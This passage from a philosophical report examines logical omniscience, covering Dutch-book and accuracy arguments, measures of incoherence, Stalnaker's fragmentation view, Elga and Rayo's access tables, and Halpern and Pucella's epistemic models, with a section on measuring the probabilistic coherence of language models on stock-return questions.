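In ordinary cases a person can find the better alternative without learning anything new. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a penalty of $0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains. Changing both credences to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.50 either way. Pettigrew cites a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues showing that, for the Brier score and a large family of similar measures, the accuracy-dominated credences are exactly those open to a Dutch book.

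The theorem guarantees that the woman with credence 0.1 in each digit also has a better alternative, but it doesn't identify it. Here are the penalties for four ways of spreading credence over the ten possible digits, and the sure profit each gives a bookmaker who trades one $1 ticket per digit and knows only that exactly one digit is correct.

| Credences | Brier penalty | Sure profit for a bookmaker who cannot compute the digit |
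|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in each digit | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.1 in each digit | 0.90 | None |
| 1 in a single wrong digit | 2.00 | None |
| 1 in the right digit | 0 | None |

Only the credences in the last row are coherent. If she tries to reach them by picking a digit and becoming certain of it, then by her current credences she has a one in ten chance of a penalty of 0 and a nine in ten chance of a penalty of 2. Her expected penalty is 1.8, twice what it would be if she kept her current credences. So the accuracy argument shows that her credences could be better, but gives her no reason to become certain of any particular digit.

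### Degrees of incoherence

De Finetti's test is pass or fail, and all bounded agents fail it. The ideal is useful to them only if there is some measure of how far they are from it. Rounding probabilities to either two or ten decimal places can make them incoherent, but few people would call the two results equally bad.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore proposed in the late 1990s to divide the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by the amount at risk. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2019) gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. She pays $1.50 in total for three $1 tickets, one on each outcome, and gets $1 back. She is certain to lose 50 cents of the $1.50 she has at risk, which is a rate of one third. One can also divide by the amount the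 bookmaker has at risk, in which case he does better to leave out the third ticket, which raises the rate to three sevenths.

Dividing by what the agent has at risk doesn't work for a single necessary falsehood, because the rate is 100% for any positive credence. If she pays 10 cents for a ticket that can't win, she is certain to lose all 10 cents. If her credence is one in a million and she pays a ten-thousandth of a cent, she is certain to lose all of that too. For failures of logical omniscience, the three statisticians therefore divide by the face value of the ticket. The rate then equals the distance between the credence and the truth value, which for a necessary falsehood is the credence itself.

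There are other ways to measure incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares measures based on coherent subsets of an agent's credences, on Dutch-book loss, and on distance to the nearest coherent credences. Staffel favours one particular Dutch-book measure together with a corresponding distance measure. Dutch-book and distance measures can match exactly. If one divides the guaranteed loss by the total face value of all the tickets, the largest rate a bookmaker can achieve equals the smallest number $\varepsilon$ such that the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than $\varepsilon$.

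Seidenfeld and his colleagues used these ideas to answer Savage's puzzle about betting on a digit of pi. They discuss the puzzle in a 2012 paper, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, and again in the 2019 slides. They concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, but argue that an incoherent agent can still learn from computation and becomes less incoherent as she learns.

Seidenfeld and colleagues compare their approach with a device from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a "stooge" withholds information from a statistician. The stooge picks points at random in a circle and reports how many fall in a certain region. He knows that the region is a square whose corners touch the circle, so its share of the area is $2/\pi$. The statistician doesn't know which region it is, so she can coherently spread her credence over all the possible shares. After $10^{16}$ points, Bayes' theorem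 gives her a credence above 0.999 that the share lies in a range narrow enough to fix the sixth digit of pi. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that one would have to specify precisely which mathematical facts the statistician is overlooking, and it isn't clear how to do that.

They prefer to tell her what the region is and let her be incoherent. She starts with the same spread of credence about $2/\pi$, which is now incoherent, and applies Bayes' theorem to the same points. They prove that her credence will almost surely concentrate on the true value and that her incoherence will fall to 0. This is an improvement on a theory under which she is at fault from the start, but it doesn't reduce the computation she needs. The error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points.

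### When it pays to be less incoherent

A measure of incoherence is only of practical interest if being less incoherent is better. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows in *Unsettled Thoughts* that there is always at least one way of bringing incoherent credences nearer to coherence that guarantees greater accuracy and less exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks this strategy needs a small tweak.

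The guarantee covers only some ways of approaching coherence. The man with a credence of 0.2 in each digit can halve them all without knowing anything about pi, and his Brier penalty will fall from 1.00 to 0.90 whatever the digit is. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves a general version of this in a preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. If an agent takes some of the constraints that coherence imposes, such as the rule that credences in exclusive and exhaustive cases add up to 1, and moves to the nearest credences that satisfy them, her penalty falls in every possible world by at least the square of the distance moved. This holds even if she still violates other constraints, provided that the ones she chose define a closed convex set. In the man's case the square of the distance is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10$.

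After that he is in the same position as the woman, and further improvement is harder. Suppose she moves a tenth of the way towards certainty in one digit, giving it a credence of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. Her penalty falls from 0.90 to 0.73 if she has picked the right digit and rises to 0.93 if she has picked a wrong one. By Staffel's result, moving towards the right digit is guaranteed to be an improvement, but she would have to compute the digit to know which of the ten it is.

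### Measuring the incoherence of language models

One can compute a guaranteed loss without knowing what happened, as long as one knows how the statements are logically related. This makes it a convenient test for language models, which give probabilities for many events that nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to fifteen models, using share prices.

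They gave each model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the possible values of the next day's return into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except the empty one and the one containing all four, which makes 14 questions. In the basic version, a model answered each question in a separate session and couldn't see its other answers. The sample had 100 stock-date pairs. A linear program then found the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of total stake.

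In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for either one. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys the separate tickets and sells the combined one makes a little over 3 cents whatever the stock does, which is 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost on average about 0.2 cents per dollar, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost about 20 cents. The models were told to give four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. They differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores per question between 0.1966 and 0.2157. But the rankings by coherence and accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

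This correlation offers idealists some encouragement, but it doesn't show that becoming coherent would make a model accurate, because a generally better model would probably do well on both measures. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. They point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

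Dragonevskiy found something close to this in practice. Testing models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, he could guarantee profits of up to 15 cents per dollar by betting against them on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in different question formats. Training against a bookmaker removed most of the incoherence between statements and their negations, but in half the runs the model gave uninformative answers until he added a penalty for poor calibration. In the 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence coincided with near-total confidence on most questions. He concludes that part of the apparent coherence is "confident degeneration".

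*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a different requirement, that a model's present predictions should match the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. It tests approximate statistical models rather than the stated credences of language models. Incoherence often changed which data these models chose to collect, but the harm from a bad choice depended mainly on how accurate the model was. The paper calls incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", which seems about right for the share-price results too.

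The most informative results for the theory of bounded agents come from Andrews and Sarkar's variations on their test of GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked all 14 questions in one query, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. Averaging over repeated answers helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical. The model could evidently respect the relations between the events when it was given them together, and its incoherence came mostly from answering the questions separately. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also increased it, and the worst of them raised it about tenfold.

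The experiment measures whether a model draws easy consequences, which this report calls logical competence, and doesn't test hard arithmetic. A child could check the logical relations in the basic version by addition. A tester could ask a model about a digit of pi in the same way, but the result would depend on what the tester put into the linear program. If the program contained only the fact that exactly one digit is correct, a model that answered 0.1 for each would be perfectly coherent. If it also contained the correct digit, the same model would lose 90 cents per dollar, more than four times the average loss of the worst model in the study. For the $10^{100}$th digit, the tester couldn't supply the correct answer.

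### Guidance from an unattainable standard

A common objection to the ideal is that a norm binds nobody if nobody can follow it. Telling someone to have the credences of an omniscient agent is like telling her to pick the winning lottery numbers. Both instructions describe a good outcome but give her no way to achieve it. More computing power would not solve the problem. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete even when the statements are built from simple unanalysed parts, and that no program can produce coherent credences for arithmetic as a whole.

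Staffel replies that an ideal can guide people who only approach it, provided that we can say what approaching it means and why it is good. The work on degrees of incoherence partly does this, and it also yields practical advice. Suppose that an agent has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three outcomes, which add up to only 0.9, and is offered a bet on the third outcome against the first that is called off if the second occurs. A coherent agent would follow Bayes' rule and use the ratio $0.4/(0.2 + 0.4)$, or about 0.67. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the incoherent agent can use it too without increasing her rate of loss. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, address the related problem that the standard rule for learning from evidence is undefined for agents who start out incoherent. They extend the betting argument for that rule to obtain a condition on plans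 for learning that applies to both coherent and incoherent agents.

This answer works well for the man who gave every digit a credence of 0.2, but it helps much less in deciding which arithmetical falsehoods a bounded agent should reject. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 both in "2 + 2 = 5" and in a wrong value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. On Seidenfeld and colleagues' measure, each credence is incoherent to degree 0.1. Each loses her 10 cents on a $1 ticket and adds 0.01 to her Brier penalty. Yet the first would make us doubt that she understands addition, while the second is what we would expect of a sensible person. An idealist can say that she has an excuse only for the second. That is surely right, but the excuse depends on how much work each refutation takes, which the distance from omniscience does not measure.

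## The view that arithmetical ignorance is about words or divided minds

Idealists hold that ordinary people fall short of the standard model, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker has long defended the view that the model is roughly right about them. In his book *Inquiry* (1984), and in papers of 1991 and 1999 on logical omniscience, he argues that someone who seems ignorant of a truth of arithmetic either lacks information about language or has all the information she needs, but in separate pieces.

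### Only one necessary falsehood

A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes. Stalnaker identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "There is a hen in the yard" expresses the set of worlds with a hen in the yard. The account explains why "It is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" and "It is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius" express the same proposition, since they are true in the same worlds.

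But "2 + 2 = 5" is true in no possible world, so it expresses the empty set. "Water is not H₂O" expresses the empty set too, and so do all nine false claims about what the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is. On this account there is only one necessary falsehood, which people can put into words in infinitely many ways, and only one necessary truth.

On Hintikka's pattern, a person believes a proposition if and only if it is true in every world that fits her beliefs. The necessarily false proposition is the empty set of worlds, so nobody can believe it as long as at least one world fits her beliefs. On this view, a child who writes "2 + 2 = 5" in her exercise book doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Everybody also believes the one necessary truth, so if Goldbach's conjecture is true, everybody believes it.

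Stalnaker accepts this, though most people would take it as a refutation, because of his view of what beliefs are. If a fuel gauge points to the halfway mark only when the tank is half full, then it points there only when the tank is not empty, so it also carries the information that the tank is not empty. Stalnaker thinks that beliefs are similar because, under good conditions, we are in the state of believing something only if it is true. A state that depends on $P$ in this way also depends on whatever $P$ entails.

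Philosophers who replace sets of worlds with more finely distinguished propositions, but still explain belief by its role in action, face much the same problem. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in *Manuscrito*, adapts an argument of Greco's to show this. Many philosophers think that to believe $P$ is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if $P$, along with your other beliefs, were true. A person who meets this condition for $P$ also meets it for everything $P$ entails, just as in the possible-worlds model.

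### Ignorance of what a sentence expresses

Stalnaker treats arithmetical ignorance as metalinguistic, meaning that it is ignorance about words. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) quotes him explaining it as "the failure to see what propositions are expressed by the expressions in question".

Some ignorance is clearly about words. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz describes a man walking about in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The man is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he just doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the word "dodecahedron" may say she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces.

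The sentence "The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7" expresses either the set of all worlds or the empty set. Which of these it expresses is contingent, because the words could have had other meanings. So there are possible worlds in which the sentence is true and others in which it is false, and a woman can coherently spread her credence over them:

$$\Pr(\text{“The } 10^{100}\text{th digit of pi is a 7” expresses a truth}) = 0.1$$

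She can do the same for the other nine digits. If she now pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when the sentence is true, she may lose her money, but no longer in every possible world. So on this account she can have a credence of one in ten, which the laws of probability seemed to rule out.

The obvious objection to treating arithmetical ignorance as ignorance about words is that someone can speak perfectly good English and still not know an arithmetical truth, and a dictionary wouldn't help her. A defender can reply that she may know what every word in a sentence means without knowing which set of worlds the whole sentence picks out. To find that out, she has to put the meanings together, which for a sentence of arithmetic means doing the calculation.

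Other objections concern behaviour. The philosopher Hartry Field compared a man who believes that he can trisect an angle of 60 degrees with one who believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. If contents are sets of possible worlds, both beliefs have the empty set as their content, yet one man gets out a compass and the other coloured pencils. Field doubted that their attitudes to different sentences could explain this difference. Jago similarly objects that a player who misses a winning strategy in chess doesn't seem to lack linguistic knowledge. Stalnaker allows that the ignorance can concern representations other than sentences, so he could say that the player fails to see what her mental picture of the board represents. This is less odd than saying that she lacks linguistic knowledge, but it makes the theory harder to test.

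Stalnaker himself recognised a more damaging objection, versions of which he credits to Lawrence Powers, Kripke and Field. Suppose that a football fan knows three things about words:

- "It is raining" expresses a truth.
- "If it is raining, the match is off" expresses a truth.
- Whenever "$A$" and "If $A$, then $B$" express truths, so does "$B$".

Each of these could have been otherwise. But "The match is off" expresses a truth in every possible world where all three hold, so the fan knows that too. In the same way, someone who knows that the axioms of PA express truths, and that the rules of inference lead from truths to truths, knows that every theorem expresses a truth. Since PA settles the digit of pi, she knows which of the ten sentences is true. "But of course I know no such thing," Stalnaker writes of his own knowledge of theorems. The metalinguistic account lets people be ignorant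 of what isolated sentences express, but it still implies that they are omniscient once they know how the sentences are connected.

### Beliefs in several compartments

Stalnaker responds by denying that people have all their information in one place. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed the absurd combination of all three. According to Lewis, his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations, and no fragment contained all three claims. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from northeast to southwest.

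Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so it is consistent and contains everything that follows from it. A person knows something if at least one of her fragments settles it. The football fan can therefore know in one fragment that "It is raining" expresses a truth, and know in another that the conditional expresses a truth, without knowing anything about the match. Likewise, a mathematician may have the axioms of PA divided among several fragments, none of which contains enough of them to settle the digit of pi.

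This explains how someone can miss a consequence, but it doesn't yet say which consequences a sensible person may miss.

### Watson, the note and the bet

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop fragmentation into a theory of rational choice. In their example, Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours to solve. He will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. It is clearly rational for Watson to look at the note. But according to standard decision theory, he is already certain of the answer, because it is a truth of logic, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

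If one simply dropped coherence, Watson could be surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo would like him to respect the obvious entailments only, by being at least as sure of the conclusion as of the premise. But long proofs consist of obvious steps, so no single assignment of credences $q$ can do this. If each line of a proof $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ obviously entails the next, and Watson respects every step, then

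$$q(A_1) \leq q(A_2) \leq \dots \leq q(A_n)$$

and so he also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, which may be far from obvious.

Elga and Rayo give each agent several probability functions, arranged in an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation with the information the agent can use in it. Their example is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. A solver may find no answer, although she uses "dreamt" correctly in essays and could say at once whether it ends in MT. One row of her table covers situations in which the word is on her mind, and gives a high probability to its ending in MT. Another row covers situations in which it isn't, and gives the same proposition a low probability. Elga and Rayo ascribe beliefs on the basis of the whole table and the behaviour it predicts, so the low probability in one row doesn't mean that she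 believes "dreamt" is misspelled.

A rational agent, on this theory, must do three things:

1. She acts so as to maximise expected utility by the probabilities in the row for her present situation.
2. In each row, she treats "and", "or" and "not" as having their normal meanings when they apply to sentences that she is attending to.
3. When she turns her attention to new sentences, she adds what is obvious about them to every row, by the ordinary rule of conditional probability.

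Every row is fully coherent about propositions, but it can still leave the agent unsure about sentences, because in some of its worlds "and" or "not" means something unusual. Someone who attends to the sentence "It is windy and rainy" as a whole, but not to "It is rainy", may even be more confident in the longer sentence than in the shorter one.

Moriarty next has Watson offered a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where $S$ says that it is sunny and $W$ that it is windy:

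$$((S \wedge \neg W) \vee S) \wedge (\neg(W \wedge S) \wedge ((S \wedge W) \vee W))$$

In a simple model from Elga and Rayo, an agent initially treats the truth of each sentence as the toss of a fair coin. If Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole, his credence in it is 1/2, and the bet seems worth £50. But he decides to think first. He attends to $S$ and $\neg W$, and sees that $S \wedge \neg W$ is true exactly when both of them are. He then attends to that conjunction together with $S$, and sees that the left half of the sentence is true exactly when $S$ is. Continuing this way, he finds that the right half requires $W$ to be true and $W \wedge S$ to be false. The whole sentence therefore requires $S$ and $W$ to be true and their conjunction to be false. His credence falls to 0, and he turns down the bet.

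Deciding to think is a choice like any other, and so is deciding which part of the sentence to examine next. Watson is rational to keep thinking if he expects enough from it. He has to combine his information when it seems worthwhile, but he doesn't have to combine all of it.

The simple version covers only "and", "or" and "not", so it treats "2 + 2 = 5" as an unanalysed sentence. One could extend it to the axioms for addition. An agent who attended to each line of the eight-step refutation would then end with a credence of 0 in the equation, while nobody could attend to every line needed to refute a false claim about the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. The extended theory would distinguish the two falsehoods by how much work each refutation takes, which the measures of incoherence could not do.

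Even so, the requirement to respect the obvious can be too strict. Elga and Rayo report an example from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, in which a poker player attends to the sentences "The card is an ace" and "The card is a heart". If she correctly gives them credences of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives 1/52 to the ace of hearts, she must give exactly 16/52 to "The card is an ace or a heart". Many of us would forgive her a slight error. Elga and Rayo agree, and expect that what is obvious to actual people is too messy for a neat mathematical definition.

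They also consider the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood his system perfectly well but did not know it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. It seems wrong to say that Frege was mistaken only about words, since he had a false belief about sets. Elga and Rayo reply that his belief was about sets, but that he showed it mainly in what he said and inferred. A table that predicts this verbal behaviour is enough to ascribe the belief to him, even if no row assigns any probability to the empty set. This reply works quite well for Frege, but less well for Field's man with the compass.

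### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang accept both the metalinguistic account and fragmentation for the sake of argument, and try to show that logical omniscience still follows. Suppose that within any one fragment, the agent knows that some premises express truths and also knows some rules of inference. The fragment is a set of possible worlds, and in each of them the premises are true and the rules lead from truths to truths. The first line that follows by one of the rules is therefore true in each world too, and by the same reasoning so is every later line, however long the proof. So within that fragment, the agent knows everything that the rules yield from the premises.

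The problem arises even when a fragment of the mind contains very little. Bjerring and Tang point out that two premises and the rules for two connectives already yield enormously complex theorems. The axioms needed for computing the digits of pi, a definition of pi and the rules of logic would all fit on an index card. If a student can hold all of these in one fragment of her mind, then on this view she knows the $10^{100}$th digit.

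A Stalnakerian can say that no fragment ever holds so much. But if even two premises and a rule must be kept in separate fragments, someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, may never conclude that it has many fountains. Such extreme fragmentation avoids omniscience by giving up logical competence. Bjerring and Tang add that they know of no psychological findings that suggest minds are so divided, though Elga and Rayo don't claim that their tables describe the mind's actual parts.

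Another defence distinguishes knowing a rule in general from knowing its instances. Students who have learned that every sentence of the form $A \to (B \to A)$ is true often fail to recognise a long example of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that this happens when someone doesn't grasp the form of the sentence. Their agent understands all her premises, so they see no other reason why she would know "$A$", "If $A$, then $B$" and the general rule, but not "$B$".

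Elga and Rayo's notion of attention gives them a better defence. If an agent attends to $A$, $B$ and $A \wedge B$, their requirement covers $B \wedge (A \wedge B)$, which she can build from those sentences in one step, but not sentences that take several more steps. Bjerring and Tang find it puzzling that a slightly longer sentence should escape the attention of someone who has all its parts in mind. But a bounded agent's attention must have a limit, and any particular limit will look arbitrary.

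The harder problem for Elga and Rayo is the general rule itself. A first-year student can state how "and" works for all sentences. If a row of her table gives this statement, understood in the normal way, a probability of 1, then "and" behaves normally in effectively all the worlds to which the row gives any weight. If the same holds for the rules for "or" and "not", she is certain of every truth that a truth table can establish.

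Elga and Rayo could treat the student's knowledge of the rule as they treat Frege's belief about sets, and ascribe it because she applies the rule to whatever sentences she attends to. Then no row would have to contain the rule in general form. Bjerring and Tang discuss a similar suggestion, and reply that even if people know rules in this way, they can also know them as general facts. This seems right, and it is especially awkward for Stalnaker's approach, because how people use the word "and" is a contingent fact, and sets of possible worlds are supposed to represent contingent facts well. If a row can't include such an ordinary fact without making the student omniscient about its consequences, then the original problem remains within the fragments.

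### Having information and being able to use it

Schwarz agrees with Stalnaker that remarks such as "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" don't settle the matter, since they may be about words. But he thinks that the hardest cases are of another kind. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits $a$ and $b$ is

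$$10a + b = 9a + (a + b)$$

and $9a$ is always divisible by 3, so the number leaves the same remainder as $a + b$. His daughter already knew every step, even if one reads the steps as facts about numerals. Similarly, a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows how all the pieces move and could follow an explanation without learning any new fact.

Schwarz finds fragmentation too crude for such cases, though they seem to suit it. The chess player can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts, but fails when she needs seven or eight. Giving her a fragment for every group of three would take 56 overlapping fragments for eight facts, and would describe her limits without explaining them. Schwarz does not think impossible worlds help either, since it is hard to say which impossible situation the player had in mind. He suggests that the real problem is retrieval. People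 store information in many formats, and have to find it and convert it into the format a task demands. This can fail for many reasons, and he is not sure that any simple general model can capture them.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes to explain the same failures by how a mind or machine processes its representations. It starts from a machine Stalnaker imagined, in which two components each register whether a different number is odd or even. Together, their results determine whether the sum of the numbers is even, but the machine can't act on that information until someone adds a third component to compare the results. Stalnaker wrote in 1991 that our lack of omniscience "is a fact about our computational limitations", and he never claimed that fragmentation explains all of it. The article argues that fragmentation isn't needed at all.

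Its main example is a machine that tests whether one formula entails another by applying a rule of inference to the first. The machine reports an entailment if it reaches the second formula within a fixed time, and otherwise stops. It may detect that $s_1$ entails $s_2$ and that $s_2$ entails $s_3$, but run out of time on the longer derivation of $s_3$ from $s_1$. Nobody has to assign the machine a coherent probability function for that situation, so Bjerring and Tang's argument doesn't apply.

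The article makes the same point about Nassau Street. If a fragment contains the claims that the street runs east to west and that the railway is parallel to it, it also contains the consequence that the railway doesn't run north to south. On Stalnaker's theory, Lewis should then have acted on this consequence in some situations. But he might never have done so. When asked to follow the railway, he might always have gone north or south, simply because he had not yet made the inference.

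Which information a machine can use also depends on its task. Suppose a machine switches on a light only for even sums above 4. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the light comes on only for sums of two odd primes. The machine can use this information to switch on the light but may be unable to use it to print "This is the sum of two odd primes", and we wouldn't credit it with knowing Goldbach's conjecture. The article keeps a version of Stalnaker's metalinguistic account for necessary truths. When the machine receives "1571" and "1591", it can't gain information about whether 1571 + 1591 is even, since the sum is even in every possible world. But it can register that the sum of its current inputs is even, which could have been false if the inputs had been different.

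This approach is more promising than fragmentation as an explanation of why people miss distant consequences, because it includes time and processing from the start. It is not yet a theory of belief because, as the article acknowledges, it has no general rule for when the ability to use some information amounts to believing something. The machine's limits are also easy to describe because they are stipulated, whereas human limits have to be discovered. Experiments indicate that some rules of inference take people more effort than others, so a model of human reasoning would need a measurement of the effort each rule takes.

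## Models that limit what the agent represents or computes

A machine that stops reasoning after a fixed time is not logically omniscient, and its ignorance can be explained without appealing to words or fragments. Epistemic logicians have long built such limits into their definitions of knowledge. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of doing this: listing the sentences the agent knows, requiring the agent to be aware of a sentence in order to know it, counting as known only what the agent's procedure for answering questions can establish, and letting the agent consider worlds where logic or arithmetic fails.

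### Four conditions for knowledge

On the standard account, an agent knows that $\varphi$, written $K\varphi$, when $\varphi$ is true at every world in $O$, the set of worlds open to her.

The syntactic approach ignores the worlds. The modeller writes down a list $C$ of sentences, and the agent knows exactly those:

$$K\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \in C$$

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness models in 1988. These keep the standard condition and add a second one, that the sentence belongs to the set $A$ of sentences the agent is aware of:

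$$K\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \text{ is true at every world in } O \text{ and } \varphi \in A$$

In models of algorithmic knowledge, the agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?":

$$K\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{the procedure returns “Yes” for } \varphi$$

The procedure is sound if every sentence that gets a "Yes" is true at every open world and every sentence that gets a "No" is false in at least one open world. The definition of algorithmic knowledge also allows unsound procedures, since a bounded agent may use a method that sometimes gives wrong answers.

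Hintikka introduced the fourth approach in a 1975 paper, and Veikko Rantala developed it in 1982. It keeps the standard condition but lets $O$ include impossible worlds. At a possible world, the truth of a long sentence depends on the truth of its parts in the usual way. At an impossible world, the modeller lists the sentences that are true there. The list may omit consequences of its own members, or contain both a sentence and its negation. The agent still knows only what is true at every open world, but fewer sentences meet that condition when impossible worlds are included.

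Each approach can model an agent who knows the rules of addition, rejects "2 + 2 = 5" and has no view on the digit of pi. Let $R$ be the two axioms for addition and $D$ the sentence "The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7". Suppose $D$ is true, and let $w$ be the actual world.

| Approach | The model | Why she knows $R$ and "2 + 2 ≠ 5" | Why she knows neither $D$ nor "not $D$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | $C$ contains $R$ and "2 + 2 ≠ 5", and nothing else | Both are on the list | Neither is on the list |
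| Awareness | Only $w$ is open; $A$ contains $R$, "2 + 2 = 5" and "2 + 2 ≠ 5" | Both are true at $w$, and she is aware of them | She is aware of neither |
| Algorithm | The procedure accepts the axioms of PA, calculates with them, and stops after using them 1,000 times | It accepts $R$ at once and refutes "2 + 2 = 5" in eight uses | It runs out of steps and returns "?" |
| Impossible worlds | $w$ and $v$ are open; the sentences true at $v$ are $R$, "2 + 2 ≠ 5" and "not $D$" | Both are true at $w$ and at $v$ | $D$ fails at $v$, and "not $D$" fails at $w$ |

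The awareness model gets the right result only if "aware of" has an unusual meaning, something like "able to work out". The agent may be thinking hard about the digit. If that made her aware of $D$, then $D$ would meet both conditions, and the model would imply that she knows it.

Awareness in its everyday sense suits a different kind of ignorance. Halpern and Pucella give the example of someone considering the possible outcomes of a military attack, some of which have never occurred to her. The modeller only has to specify which basic notions she lacks, and she is then unaware of exactly the sentences that contain them. Most economists who model failures of omniscience do it this way.

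### Where the four are equivalent

In one sense, the choice among the four approaches makes no difference. For any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which that description is true and the agent knows exactly those sentences. Halpern and Pucella review this theorem.

The proof is easy. For the syntactic approach, one puts the sentences on the list. For the algorithm, one chooses a procedure that returns "Yes" for those sentences and no others. For impossible worlds, one makes a single world open, where exactly those sentences are true. For awareness, one makes no world open to the agent and puts exactly those sentences in her awareness set. Every sentence is then true at every open world, since there are none, so she knows exactly the sentences in her awareness set.

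Therefore, none of the four approaches, in its most general form, contains any law of knowledge. Each allows an agent to know "$A$ and $B$" without knowing $A$, as an arbitrary list does, so a modeller who wants the agent to have some logical competence has to add explicit assumptions.

The trick with no open worlds is also implausible as a model of anyone's mind, since on the standard condition such an agent would know that 2 + 2 = 5. If at least one possible world must be open, the four approaches are no longer equivalent, because everything an agent knows in an awareness model must then be true together at that world. If $K$ stands for belief, which can be false, a child who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 has no awareness model of this kind, because the equation is false at every possible world. She has an impossible-worlds model, provided that all the worlds open to her may be impossible. The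 other two approaches can also represent her, because their conditions for knowledge don't refer to open worlds.

### What probability changes

In these models, an agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the open worlds where the sentence is true. The probabilities of all the open worlds must add up to 1, so there must be at least one open world. This rules out the construction with no open worlds that made awareness as flexible as the other approaches.

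Halpern and Pucella use the example of Alice, who doesn't know whether some number $n$ is prime, though she could find out with enough time and energy. Suppose $n$ is prime. An awareness model can represent her ignorance with one world, where $n$ is prime, and an awareness set that leaves out the sentence "$n$ is prime". She then doesn't know that $n$ is prime, but her credence that it is prime is 1, because this one world has all the probability. Adding more possible worlds would not help, because $n$ is prime in all of them. The awareness set affects what she knows but not her credences. At most, she can fail to notice that two equivalent sentences have the same probability for her.

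With impossible worlds, the modeller can make two worlds open to Alice, one where $n$ is prime and one where it is composite, and give them probabilities of, say, 1/3 and 2/3. Similarly, for the digit of pi, the modeller can use ten open worlds, one for each possible value, and give each a probability of 0.1. $R$ and "2 + 2 ≠ 5" are true at all ten, and "2 + 2 = 5" is true at none. Nine of these worlds are impossible, but the agent doesn't know which nine. Her credence is 0 in "2 + 2 = 5" and 0.1 in each value of the digit, as we would expect of a sensible person.

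The drawback is that the laws of probability no longer hold in general. Halpern and Pucella prove that if all the open worlds may be impossible, hardly any constraints remain except that credences lie between 0 and 1 and that whatever the agent knows has a credence above 0. For example, suppose each of the ten worlds lists two values of the digit as correct: 0 and 1 at the first world, 1 and 2 at the second, and so on, with 9 and 0 at the last. Each value is then correct at two worlds, so the agent has a credence of 0.2 in each, like the man who paid $2 for his ten tickets. Her credences in the ten values add up to 2, even though the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1.

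An impossible-worlds model can thus represent the sensible bettor and the foolish one equally well. The first model is sensible because its builder listed exactly one value of the digit at each world.

### Knowledge and subject matter

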